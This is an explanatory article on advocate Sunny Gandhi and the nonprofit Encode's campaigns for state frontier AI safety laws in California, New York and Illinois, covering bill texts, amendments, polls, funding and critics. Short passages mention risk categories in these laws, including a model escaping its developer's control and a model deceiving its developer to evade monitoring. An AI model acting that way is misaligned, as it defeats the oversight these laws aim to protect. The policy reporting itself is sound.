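# Sunny Gandhi and Encode's campaign for state laws on frontier AI safety

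## Who is Sunny Gandhi, and what is Encode?

Sunny Gandhi is a Washington, D.C., advocate for artificial intelligence (AI) safety laws. He is co-executive director of Encode, a small US nonprofit, and has worked on four state bills aimed at the companies that build the most capable AI models: California's SB 1047 and SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) and Illinois's SB 315. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, and the other three are now law.

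In August 2026, TIME magazine put Gandhi, then 24, on its list of the 100 most influential people in AI. The accompanying profile, *Sunny Gandhi* (2026), describes Encode as a major force in pushing states towards regulation, and Gandhi as the leader of that effort. The profile is useful as an outside view, but profiles of one person tend to credit that person with a team's work, and Encode's own account shares the credit more widely.

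### Career and titles

Gandhi came to politics from computing. Encode's *Sunny Gandhi*, his current staff biography, lists a computer science degree from Indiana University and technical work at NASA. An older biography, Tech Policy Press' *Sunny Gandhi*, adds work at the consultancy Deloitte and a nuclear energy company. It also lists a paper at AAAI, an AI conference, and a part in "pioneering" a legal reasoning benchmark presented at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. The benchmark, LegalBench, is a collection of tasks that measure how well language models reason about law, and about forty people wrote it together.

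Gandhi was Encode's vice president of political affairs during the fights over SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Many pages still give him that title, including Tech Policy Press and Federalist Society's *Sunny Gandhi*, a speaker's page at the conservative legal organisation. He probably became co-executive director in the first four months of 2026, judging mainly by the dates for Adam Billen, who now shares the post. Billen was still vice president of public policy in January 2026, when he commented on a new Utah bill in Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*. Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) gave his title as co-executive director by 22 April. One version of Encode's staff page lists both men under the new title but still gives their old titles in the biographies underneath, which suggests that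 Encode promoted them together. The earliest firm date for Gandhi himself is July 2026, when NBC 5 Chicago used the new title in a report on the Illinois signing that Encode reposted.

### From student network to professional advocacy

Sneha Revanur founded Encode in July 2020, when she was a 15-year-old high school student in California. For its first years it was called Encode Justice, and unpaid students ran it. Encode Justice's biography of one of its student officers, *Kashyap Rajesh*, describes a global network of more than 50 chapters, and in press releases from late 2024 Encode still claimed to have 1,300 young people "across every inhabited continent".

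Encode's first concern was flawed software rather than catastrophe. Revanur told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, in a May 2026 interview that her motivating example was criminal justice, where she feared officials would hand decisions to biased or unreliable software because they overrated it. OpenAI released ChatGPT during her first year at Stanford, and she found that she had been badly wrong about how far the technology could go. She now worries that society is underrating it. Friends had already tried and failed to convince her of this, but using the models every day changed her mind.

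Encode also changed how it works. Revanur says the volunteer network could get many people to call a member of Congress, but that turning those calls into political results was very hard and not worth the effort. She came to doubt, too, that anyone could honestly claim to speak for the public on AI, since people's views are so varied and often half-formed. Encode now brings together groups that already hold a position, such as child-safety organisations, bereaved parents and performers who fear voice cloning, and lets them speak for themselves. Her interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, raised the worry that a time of public anger about AI looks like the wrong moment to give up grassroots organising. Revanur's answer is reasonable up to a point, but the change has a drawback. A group without a mass membership has to show public support in other ways, through coalition letters and polls, and Encode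 commissions some of those polls itself.

Encode is now a "small advocacy team", according to its home page. Its staff page lists ten people, seven of them in Washington. Revanur is president. Gandhi appears to work on political affairs, judging by his old title and the campaigns in his biographies. He led Encode's side of the SB 1047 campaign and its work on nuclear weapons policy, and helped lead its campaign to keep OpenAI under the control of its nonprofit. Billen works on public policy. He speaks for Encode on child safety and deepfakes, and runs monthly calls that coordinate hundreds of allies against federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer whom OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025, is general counsel and has led legal strategy and state policy as vice president of state affairs. Seve Christian directs California policy and was previously the lead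 legislative staffer on SB 53.

These roles overlap in practice. Encode's biographies credit both Gandhi and Billen with defeating federal preemption in 2025, while Revanur, describing the same coalition, singles out Billen. TIME presents Gandhi as the leader of the state campaigns, but state policy was formally Calvin's job. The notice for a talk Calvin gave at Harvard calls him a central figure behind SB 53. These accounts don't contradict each other, since ten people can easily share a campaign, but "Encode helped to pass" is usually a safer phrase than "Gandhi passed".

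### Who pays for it

Encode's policy, set out on its *Donate* page, is not to take money from corporations, foreign governments or executives at frontier AI companies. It does accept gifts from those companies' ordinary employees, and reports having received some from staff at every one of them. Its named funders include the Heising-Simons Foundation, the Archewell Foundation, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute, which itself campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The policy prevents the most obvious conflict of interest, in which a company pays for the rules it would like. As worded, though, it would not rule out a gift from a senior researcher who has a large shareholding but is not an executive.

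The sharpest criticism of Encode's funding comes from the right. The Washington Examiner's *Organizations with strong ties to the Left influenced AI policy* reports that in 2023 Revanur named the Omidyar Network, the billionaire Pierre Omidyar's philanthropy, as her main source of funds. Tax documents for 2024 list $125,000 from Hopelab, which belongs to the same philanthropic group, and $100,000 from Heising-Simons. Together these grants would hardly pay a staff of ten, so they can be only part of what Encode now spends. The newspaper also reports that several staff members came from Democratic offices or progressive groups, and that old blog posts criticising the immigration authorities have disappeared from Encode's site.

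Billen replied that Encode is nonpartisan and works with anyone who shares its aims, citing its support for a bill by the Republican senator Ted Cruz. The funding is documented, but the newspaper offers more association than evidence for the claim that this money dictates Encode's positions. The bills the newspaper complains about in Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee all had Republican authors.

The same reporting shows that Encode is itself a small lobby. In January 2026, it gave $10,000 to Utah representative Doug Fiefia's campaign, shortly before he introduced an AI safety bill that Encode supported. Encode and an allied nonprofit, the Secure AI Project, together spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying in Nebraska between January and mid-March.

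### Federal work

Gandhi's record also includes work on two federal laws. The first is Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for the 2025 fiscal year, which Congress passed in December 2024. According to Encode, the provision allows AI in early warning and strategic communications but makes it US policy that launching a nuclear weapon must always require a positive human act by the President. Encode helped the armed services committees of both chambers develop the text and led a coalition of former defence officials, arms control experts and AI safety researchers that supported it. "Until today, there were zero laws governing AI use in nuclear weapons systems," Gandhi said when it became law. The second is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires online platforms to have a process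 for removing them. Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, another advocacy group, led more than 30 organisations in urging the House to pass it. Gandhi's biography says he worked on that campaign, though Billen spoke for Encode publicly.

### The terms of the debate

All four state bills concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so the bills identify these models mainly by the computing power used to train them, which a developer can calculate before anyone knows what the finished model can do. Computing power is a proxy for capability, and a model trained with too little of it to qualify could in principle still be dangerous.

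The campaign focuses on catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model materially contributes to mass casualties or very large property damage. SB 1047 used the term "critical harm". *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, lists three routes to such harm under the Illinois law: help with weapons, attacks that a model carries out autonomously, and a model's escape from its developer's control. This definition excludes many harms that people already blame on AI, such as biased hiring software or chatbots that encourage a teenager's despair. Encode addresses some of those harms through separate bills.

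The main tool in these bills is the safety framework, a developer's written plan for testing its models and managing catastrophic risk. (SB 1047 called it a safety and security protocol.) Revanur concedes that many companies were already submitting such plans voluntarily. She sees a larger gain from the California and New York laws in that well-resourced states are building offices able to regulate AI, which could act quickly if the federal government does not. Developers still write their own plans. Illinois has added an independent third-party audit, but the NYU centre describes this as confirming that companies comply with their own standards, so the laws' effect depends largely on how demanding those standards are.

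In California, a co-sponsor is an outside organisation that formally backs a bill and helps to write and promote it. The legislator who carries the bill is its author. Encode co-sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53, and Revanur says that this allowed it to be present for many of the negotiations, even if the author, Senator Scott Wiener, made the larger decisions. Advocates in other states rarely get such access. In New York, a bill's sponsors are themselves legislators, and the RAISE Act's were Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores. Encode therefore says that it "formally sponsored" SB 53 but only that it "helped pass" the laws in New York and Illinois.

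A state bill must pass both chambers of the legislature before it goes to the governor, who can sign or veto it. Legislators can override a veto with a large enough majority, but in California they almost never do. The governor therefore has great power over a bill that hundreds of people have spent a year negotiating. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said in Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* that governors' offices are "where the proverbial buck stops" and that his company had particular success in shaping the California and New York laws through them.

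In New York, the governor's deadline to act on a bill starts only when the legislature delivers it. Legislators there passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but it didn't reach Governor Kathy Hochul until 9 December, according to *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act*, an online post that followed its progress. She signed it ten days later (New York State Senate, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, 2025). Illinois moved faster. Its legislature passed SB 315 in late May 2026, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, making Illinois the third state with such a law (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

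The four bills and their fates, in order:

- 29 September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047.
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signed SB 53.
- 19 December 2025: Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act.
- 6 July 2026: Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

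## What did he argue for California's SB 1047, and how did he answer its critics?

Gandhi defended SB 1047 at two committee hearings, in a newspaper commentary and in an open letter to members of Congress. Encode co-sponsored the bill with the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Economic Security California Action. Much of the dispute was about what the bill would do, and its wording supports some of Gandhi's claims better than others.

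### What the final bill required

The final text, archived in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, if that computing power cost more than $100 million at market prices. Wiener, the bill's author, told legislators in July 2024 that no such model existed yet but that some soon would. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the number of operations, but the $100 million minimum would have changed only with inflation.

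The bill mainly required developers to take "reasonable care" against critical harm, the ordinary standard of negligence law. A developer had to take sensible precautions but didn't have to guarantee that nothing would go wrong. A court would have considered the quality of the company's safety framework, whether the company followed it, and how it compared with those of similar developers. Critical harm included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model's own criminal conduct under little human supervision. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

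The duties followed the life of a model:

- **Before training**, the developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety framework, publishing a redacted copy.
- **Before release**, it had to test whether the model could cause critical harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and add safeguards. It could not release a model that still posed an unreasonable risk.
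- **Every year**, it had to send the attorney general a statement of compliance signed by a senior executive and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor. It had 72 hours to report a safety incident.

The shutdown requirement covered only models and copies that the developer controlled. Companies renting out very large amounts of computing power had to check who their customers were. Employees could report safety concerns to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner without retaliation, even about a model too small to be covered by the rest of the bill.

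Only the attorney general could sue over a developer's safety failures. If a violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a later violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, those limits were $10 million and $30 million. For other violations, the attorney general could seek a court order but not a fine.

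The bill also proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups that could not afford their own. It would have set up a consortium to design the cluster, but only if the legislature provided the money.

### What the August amendments removed

The amended bill was softer than the one companies had fought in early summer. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists amended versions from 19 and 22 August. According to KQED's *California Blinks*, Wiener removed the attorney general's power to sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe occurred, along with a planned state division for oversight and enforcement. KQED's summary is slightly too broad, since the bill still allowed court orders and, for imminent threats, fines.

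The amendments also removed the threat of perjury charges. In July, *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) described a version in which developers had to certify their compliance "under penalty of perjury". The final bill required only a signed statement. Some opponents had warned that developers could go to prison over an honest mistake, but this was never true, because perjury requires a deliberate lie. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) listed perjury and the "kill switch" among the provisions that opponents had misdescribed. The changes also made some on the other side think less of the bill. Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of the AI industry, told KQED that it had become mainly symbolic.

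### His case to the legislature

Gandhi's testimony of 23 April 2024, recorded in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Governmental Organization* (2024), was mostly a moral appeal on behalf of the young. He granted that AI could bring immense benefits in medicine and on climate change, but called AI help with designing biological weapons and large-scale cyberattacks "real and urgent" risks. He said governments had failed his generation on climate change, gun violence and mental health, and he refused to let the same happen with AI. He closed by speaking for "the millions of young people I represent", though Encode claimed about 1,000 members at the time. Its founder has since come to doubt that anyone can speak for the public in this way.

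By 2 July he had a better argument, recorded in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024). He said almost every major AI lab had promised similar measures at a summit in Seoul about a month earlier, so the bill was "simply codifying" what the industry already accepted as best practice. He also asked what might have happened if someone had made Facebook study the effects of its algorithms a decade before.

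The Seoul argument was awkward for the companies, because a firm that means to keep a promise has less reason to fear a law requiring it. But "simply" was too strong, because unlike a pledge, the bill carried penalties and let a public enforcer take companies to court. Assemblymember Joe Patterson agreed that companies should test their models but worried about the penalties. He told Wiener that nobody on either side had described the bill to him as "light touch".

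### Was it too early to require testing?

In August, Nancy Pelosi, Zoe Lofgren and seven other House Democrats from California came out against the bill. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Gandhi accused them of echoing industry talking points, intentionally or not, and answered their objections one by one.

Their main complaint was that the science of AI testing was too immature. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had similarly told the July hearing that the state would be regulating hypothetical risks with hypothetical tests. He said nobody regulated cars in 1900, and he wanted the state to fund research into good public benchmarks and let competition push companies to do well on them. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had also called the bill premature in June, as Goldman reported, because he wanted the industry to agree on its own safety policies first.

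Gandhi replied that society doesn't need perfect information about a risk before reducing it. The bill required only reasonable care, and leading labs had already promised the White House to do this kind of testing. This is a good answer to the demand for delay, because a standard of reasonable care can rise as tests improve, whereas Stoica's plan relies on companies continuing to care about their scores. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about uncertainty, because a developer can't easily know what a court will later call reasonable while tests are poor and practices unsettled.

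According to Gandhi, the House Democrats also claimed that developers would have to follow testing guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, had not yet written. He disputed both parts of the claim. He was right that developers would not have to follow the guidance, since the final text required them only to "consider" it along with industry practice. But he did not mention an indirect link, which was that the state's binding rules for auditors, due by 2027, had to be consistent with federal guidance. To show that NIST had already written guidance, he cited recommendations it had released in July 2024. These show that some guidance existed, but not that the work was finished. In late September, Newsom still described the federal AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST, as developing its guidance on national security risks.

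Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, had complained of "hypothetical risks" in a letter to Wiener. Gandhi answered with his boldest factual claim, that AI systems had "already provided practical assistance with acquiring biological weapons". He added that researchers had turned GPT-4, then a leading OpenAI model, into a rudimentary website hacker.

Gandhi's claim about weapons, as he worded it, proves less than it seems to. A chatbot that repeats what is in a library has given assistance of a kind, but the bill excluded harm from information that people could easily find elsewhere. Gandhi did not say how much a model adds to a search engine and a textbook, which is the comparison that matters. The systems he was describing were also too small for the bill to cover. They were evidence for a forecast about larger models, and a reasonable forecast was enough to justify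 a duty to test, though it did not show that the harm already existed.

### Open models and the $10 million rule

The most substantive objection came from people who build on open models, which anyone can download and alter. Lofgren argued that the bill would hold the original developer liable for other people's misuse, so developers would stop releasing such models and small firms would lose access to technology they could never afford to build. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047* called the bill a gradual "phasing out" of open models near the frontier. Stoica predicted that within a year everyone would be using open models from abroad, probably Chinese ones. By his own count, though, three of the six best open models were already Chinese, and SB 1047 had not caused that.

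Gandhi replied to critics that the shutdown duty did not apply to copies outside the developer's control, which is correct. He also said the bill "creates" CalCompute, which overstates what it did, since it only commissioned a plan and did not fund even that. Finally, he said that if another developer spent more than $10 million fine-tuning an open model (training it further on new data), responsibility for safety would pass to that developer.

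Gandhi's last point omits one of the rule's two conditions. Suppose that company A releases a covered model openly and company B spends $12 million fine-tuning it. By Gandhi's account, B is responsible. Under the final text, B would be responsible only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The bill's main thresholds imply a price of about $100 million for 10²⁶ operations, or about $30 million for 3 × 10²⁵. Company A would therefore remain responsible unless computing power had become at least 60% cheaper than those thresholds imply.

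If B spends only $4 million, it falls below the dollar threshold whatever the price of computing. Zvi Mowshowitz, a supporter of the bill, concluded in his summary, *Guide to SB 1047*, that A therefore stays responsible, which is surely what the drafters intended. But the bill's clumsy definition of a fine-tuned copy for which A remains responsible mentions only fine-tuning that costs more than $10 million, so a determined lawyer could have argued that nobody was responsible for the $4 million version. A court would probably have rejected this argument, because A's original model would still have "materially enabled" any harm that followed.

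The original developer therefore kept responsibility in more cases than Gandhi's letter suggested, and Lofgren's worry was more justified than he acknowledged. Still, Company A only had to take reasonable care before release, including care about how others might modify the model, and was not responsible for every misuse. Wiener also told the July hearing that people could already sue the developer of an open model under ordinary law. But a developer cannot recall an open model, so reasonable care might well have meant not releasing a really dangerous one. Supporters could defend that result as the purpose of the bill, but it would have been unfair to tell open-source developers that it would never happen.

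### Would companies leave California?

The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) reported that more than 130 startup founders and Y Combinator, which funds startups, signed a letter claiming the bill's vague language could "kill California tech". The House Democrats feared that companies would incorporate elsewhere or not release their models in the state.

Critics warned that the bill would drive companies out of California. Gandhi answered that moving would achieve nothing, because the bill covered any company doing business in the state, and that no sensible company would abandon what he called the world's fifth-largest economy to avoid a modest compliance cost. He quoted AnnaLee Saxenian, a Berkeley scholar of Silicon Valley, who thought balanced rules would strengthen the region's advantage. Wiener added that opponents had predicted the same exodus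 over California's data privacy law, and that it never happened.

This reply is convincing about headquarters, because the bill defined a developer by what it trained, not by where it had its offices. It is weaker on whether companies would hold back or delay particular models, and it does not address Stoica's separate fear that researchers would take their careers abroad. Newsom vetoed the bill, so these predictions were never tested.

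Gandhi went further in a commentary that August, CalMatters' *California shouldn’t buy Big Tech talking point*. He wrote that most startups and researchers would "feel no impact from this bill". The bill would have placed no direct duties on them, but a startup that builds on another company's open model would be affected if the bill led that company not to release its next one. The California Chamber of Commerce had already made this point at the July hearing. The commentary also devoted a paragraph to "tech zealots" who dream of machines replacing humanity; such people exist, but Lofgren and Stoica were not among them.

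### Present harms, and leaving it to Congress

Other critics wanted lawmakers to address the harm AI was already causing. Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team, told Goldman that he would love to see rules against non-consensual deepfake pornography. Gandhi called this a false choice. He agreed that SB 1047 did nothing about deepfakes or misinformation, but said Encode was working on those too. Gandhi had the stronger argument, since Newsom signed 17 other bills on generative AI that year, by KQED's count, and SB 1047 evidently did not crowd them out.

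Lofgren also thought the matter belonged to Congress. Gandhi replied that she and her colleagues should then write a federal law, which could override California's if they wished. He listed laws Congress had failed to pass over the years, including comprehensive ones on data privacy and the harms of social media. Lofgren's committee had recently advanced nine AI bills, but KQED found none as broad as SB 1047. The same reasoning had already won at least one vote in April, when state senator Scott Wilk, who had previously abstained on the bill, said somebody had to act if the federal government would not. Gandhi's reply did not address the burden of fifty states each writing their own rules, which became a much larger dispute in 2025.

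### What the polls measured

Gandhi told the House Democrats that they were defying their own voters, 77% of whom supported the bill. Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) attributes the figure to David Binder Research. Economic Security Project Action co-sponsored the bill, and its press release gives the poll result but not the question asked.

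The wording of poll questions about SB 1047 matters a great deal. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) reported a Bold Decision poll in which 46% opposed the bill. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), which campaigns for regulation, found 59% in favour in its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024). After complaints about its earlier polling, AIPI wrote a new questionnaire with Dean Ball, a policy researcher who opposed the bill, and published the results as *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

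| Poll of Californians, 2024 | What respondents read first | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, cited by Economic Security Project Action | Not given in the release | 77% | Not given |
| AIPI, July | Arguments from both sides, in AIPI's wording | 59% | 20% |
| Bold Decision, reported by Rosenblatt, August | Warnings about fines on small startups and lost jobs | 28% | 46% |
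| AIPI with Dean Ball, September | Arguments from both sides, in agreed wording | 62% | 25% |

Bold Decision told respondents that the bill could make "small startup companies" pay tens of millions of dollars for disobeying "state bureaucrats". It did not mention the $100 million threshold, weapons or cyberattacks. Support differed by 34 points between that poll and the joint one about five weeks later. Few voters can have had a settled opinion of SB 1047, and many were reacting to the description the pollsters gave them.

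The joint poll is the best of the four, though its first question put the supporters' case last, which may have made it easier to remember. After reading a longer list of arguments, 54% of respondents agreed more with the supporters and 28% with the opponents. These lower figures are sometimes confused with support for the bill itself. When the pollsters named prominent people on each side, the gap narrowed again, to 48% against 33%. Gandhi was right that more Californians supported the bill than opposed it, but the 77% figure was a poor guide to how firm that support was.

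### The veto

The bill passed the Assembly 49 to 15 and the Senate 29 to 9, according to Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, which is sympathetic to the bill's supporters. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

Newsom's reasons for the veto differed somewhat from those opponents had been giving. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe and might have to act without Congress, but he objected to regulating models by their size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a company used a model in a high-risk setting, and that it applied strict standards to large models even for basic tasks. He added that any such law had to rest on evidence about how AI was developing.

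Gandhi's statement that day appeared in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. "This veto is disappointing but we will not be stopped by it," he said, warning that without safeguards people might soon use AI to disrupt the financial system, shut down the power grid or create biological weapons. He did not mention smaller models, and there is no known reply from him on that point. The point was awkward for him because his letter to the House Democrats had reassured them that the bill covered only the models of "billion- and trillion-dollar companies".

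Other supporters did reply. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, found it absurd that Newsom rejected the bill for sparing small developers only weeks after warning of its chilling effect. Astral Codex Ten noted that opponents had demanded that exemption. These replies damage Newsom's credibility more than his point, which has some force. Wiener himself had told senators in April about an AI model that generated tens of thousands of highly toxic compounds in 2022, and that model was necessarily far below the bill's threshold. The state agency could not have closed the gap later, because the bill's text fixed the $100 million minimum. But the gap is a reason to add a rule for specialised models rather than leave the largest ones without any.

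The complaint about high-risk settings is weaker. A general-purpose model that can help someone make a pathogen is dangerous even in an ordinary chat, and a developer can't withdraw an open model after learning how people are using it.

Two years later, Gandhi described the veto to TIME as "a real punch in the face". He also learned from it where the political risks were, and Encode returned with narrower bills.

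## What did Encode help to pass after the veto?

Encode helped to pass three narrower laws, in California, New York and Illinois. The California and New York laws make AI companies disclose their safety practices and report serious incidents, and the Illinois law adds a third-party audit of whether companies follow their own plans. TIME describes the strategy as incremental, which fits the results, but the sequence was less planned than that suggests. Earlier versions of the California and New York bills also required annual third-party audits, but both lost them in negotiation, and Illinois was the first state where the audit survived.

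The three laws share most of their definitions. The threshold for a frontier model is 10²⁶ computing operations, as in SB 1047, but the laws set no minimum cost. Any later fine-tuning by the developer counts towards the total number of operations. A "large frontier developer" is a company that has trained or begun to train such a model and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A risk counts as catastrophic if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Most of the duties apply only to large developers.

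### California's SB 53

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts to propose a better approach. The group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In June 2025 the group recommended more disclosure by developers, a system for reporting incidents, and stronger protection for whistleblowers.

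Wiener could now present a second bill as the governor's own policy. On 9 July 2025 he announced amendments that added these ideas to SB 53, until then a bill about whistleblowers and CalCompute. In a press release that day, Encode AI (2025), as Encode then called itself, said the bill codified voluntary commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Gandhi had made the same argument for SB 1047, where it was overstated, but it fit SB 53 much better because the new bill had no duty of reasonable care, no ban on releasing a dangerous model and no shutdown requirement.

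Under the final text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous, what it does about them, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. It must also cover models used only internally. With each new model, the company must publish a transparency report summarising its risk assessments and how far outsiders were involved. About every three months, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from internal use. Smaller frontier developers only have to publish basic facts, such as a model's release date and intended uses.

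Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, including for breaking its own framework. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025).

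The bill lost a lot in its last weeks. An analysis for legislators, California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), lists the changes made to satisfy opponents. They include:

- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- The annual audits, due to start in 2030, disappeared.
- The revenue threshold for large developers rose from $100 million to $500 million.
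- Contractors lost their whistleblower protection.
- Companies no longer had to publish their assessments of risks from internal use.
- The attorney general lost the power to update which developers the law covers. The Department of Technology can now only recommend changes to the legislature.

Another cut concerned unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run a copy of the model. The version described in the committee's July analysis counted any such access as a critical safety incident, but the final law counts it only if it results in death or bodily injury. A foreign intelligence service could steal a frontier model, and the company would not have to report it to California until somebody was hurt. This was probably the worst of the cuts, because reports are mainly valuable as warnings. The only incident that developers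 must report before any harm occurs is a model deceiving its own developer to evade controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk.

Like SB 1047, the law also omits smaller, specialised models, a gap Newsom had criticised. It covers only models "designed for generality of output" and reserves most of its duties for rich companies. Newsom's own experts had warned against thresholds based on a company's size, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek as a small company with an influential model. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups quoted that warning in a letter opposing the bill unless legislators amended it. Newsom signed the bill anyway, so the lighter duties probably mattered more to him than the coverage. Legislators conceded in the bill's findings that smaller companies' models might need another law in future.

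### New York's RAISE Act

The RAISE Act changed even more. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as introduced in March 2025, required an annual third-party audit and protected whistleblowers. The version that passed in June had neither provision but was still much stronger than SB 53. It banned large developers from deploying a model that posed "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", which was in effect the central prohibition of SB 1047, the bill Newsom had vetoed nine months earlier. It also required appropriate safeguards and test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. Penalties could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

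Hochul signed the bill in December on the understanding that legislators would rewrite it. She objected in her signing memorandum that it would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that repealed the June text and replaced it with one modelled closely on SB 53.

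The replacement, published by the New York State Senate (2026), has no ban on deploying dangerous models and no general duty to add safeguards. It adopts California's narrower definition of an incident. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the maximum penalties fell to $1 million and $3 million, and that the law now identifies large developers by revenue instead of spending on computing power. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

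New York did keep its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The rewrite also added an office, absent from the June bill, in the Department of Financial Services. The office will run the law and can write rules, including requirements for further disclosures. To develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, a large developer must file a statement that identifies its main owners and pay a share of the office's costs. A permanent staff with power to make rules could eventually matter more than the size of the fines, though that depends on whom the state hires and what they require.

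New York's amended statute does not require audits, though published summaries disagree on this. The official code page, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), shows no section on audits, and companies only have to describe how they use third parties to assess risks. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* does list an audit duty, and the confusion probably comes from the March 2025 draft.

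### Illinois and the third-party audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the enacted text of SB 315, copies most of its wording from California's law. It goes further by requiring every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company qualifies as large, whichever is later.

Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must have experience working with experts on frontier model safety. It gets access to unredacted documents, although the company can make it read them on the premises and restrict note-taking. The auditor then reports whether the company has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. The company has 30 days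 to publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials can also request the report, but the company may redact their copy too.

As the act is worded, the audit covers the section on safety frameworks, transparency reports and truthful statements, but not the separate section on reporting incidents. Levi and colleagues describe it more broadly, as covering the act's obligations in general. The auditor doesn't have to judge whether a framework is any good. Still, the audit should reveal whether a company ran the tests it promised to run, which outsiders can't easily find out now. The blog anintent quotes Scott Wisor, policy director at the Secure AI Project, as saying that AI companies currently "grade their own homework".

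A practical objection is that hardly anyone is ready to do this work. The act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". Accountants have these for financial statements, but nobody has yet settled them for the safety of frontier models. In July 2025, the California committee proposed audits but delayed them until 2030, two years later than Illinois will start, to give what it called a "nascent industry" time to grow.

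The law partly addresses this objection. Auditors have about 18 months to prepare between the signing and the date the audit duty begins, and the rule on expertise should stop a company from hiring an accountancy firm that knows nothing about AI. But the law doesn't assign anyone to write standards or license auditors, whereas SB 1047 would have had the state issue binding rules for auditors. The first few audits may therefore set the standard for later ones, and the companies will choose and pay the auditors who conduct them.

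### What one company would owe

The laws differ most in speed, penalties and outside checks:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
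| Third-party audit | None | None | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act | Yes |
| Disclosure statement and fees | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |

For example, a developer with a frontier model and steady revenue of $600 million a year owes these duties only to California at the end of 2026. On 1 January 2027, it must have disclosure statements on file in New York and Illinois, and from then on it must report incidents to those states within 72 hours. A year later, it also needs an auditor. It can probably use one safety framework for all three states, since the required contents are almost identical.

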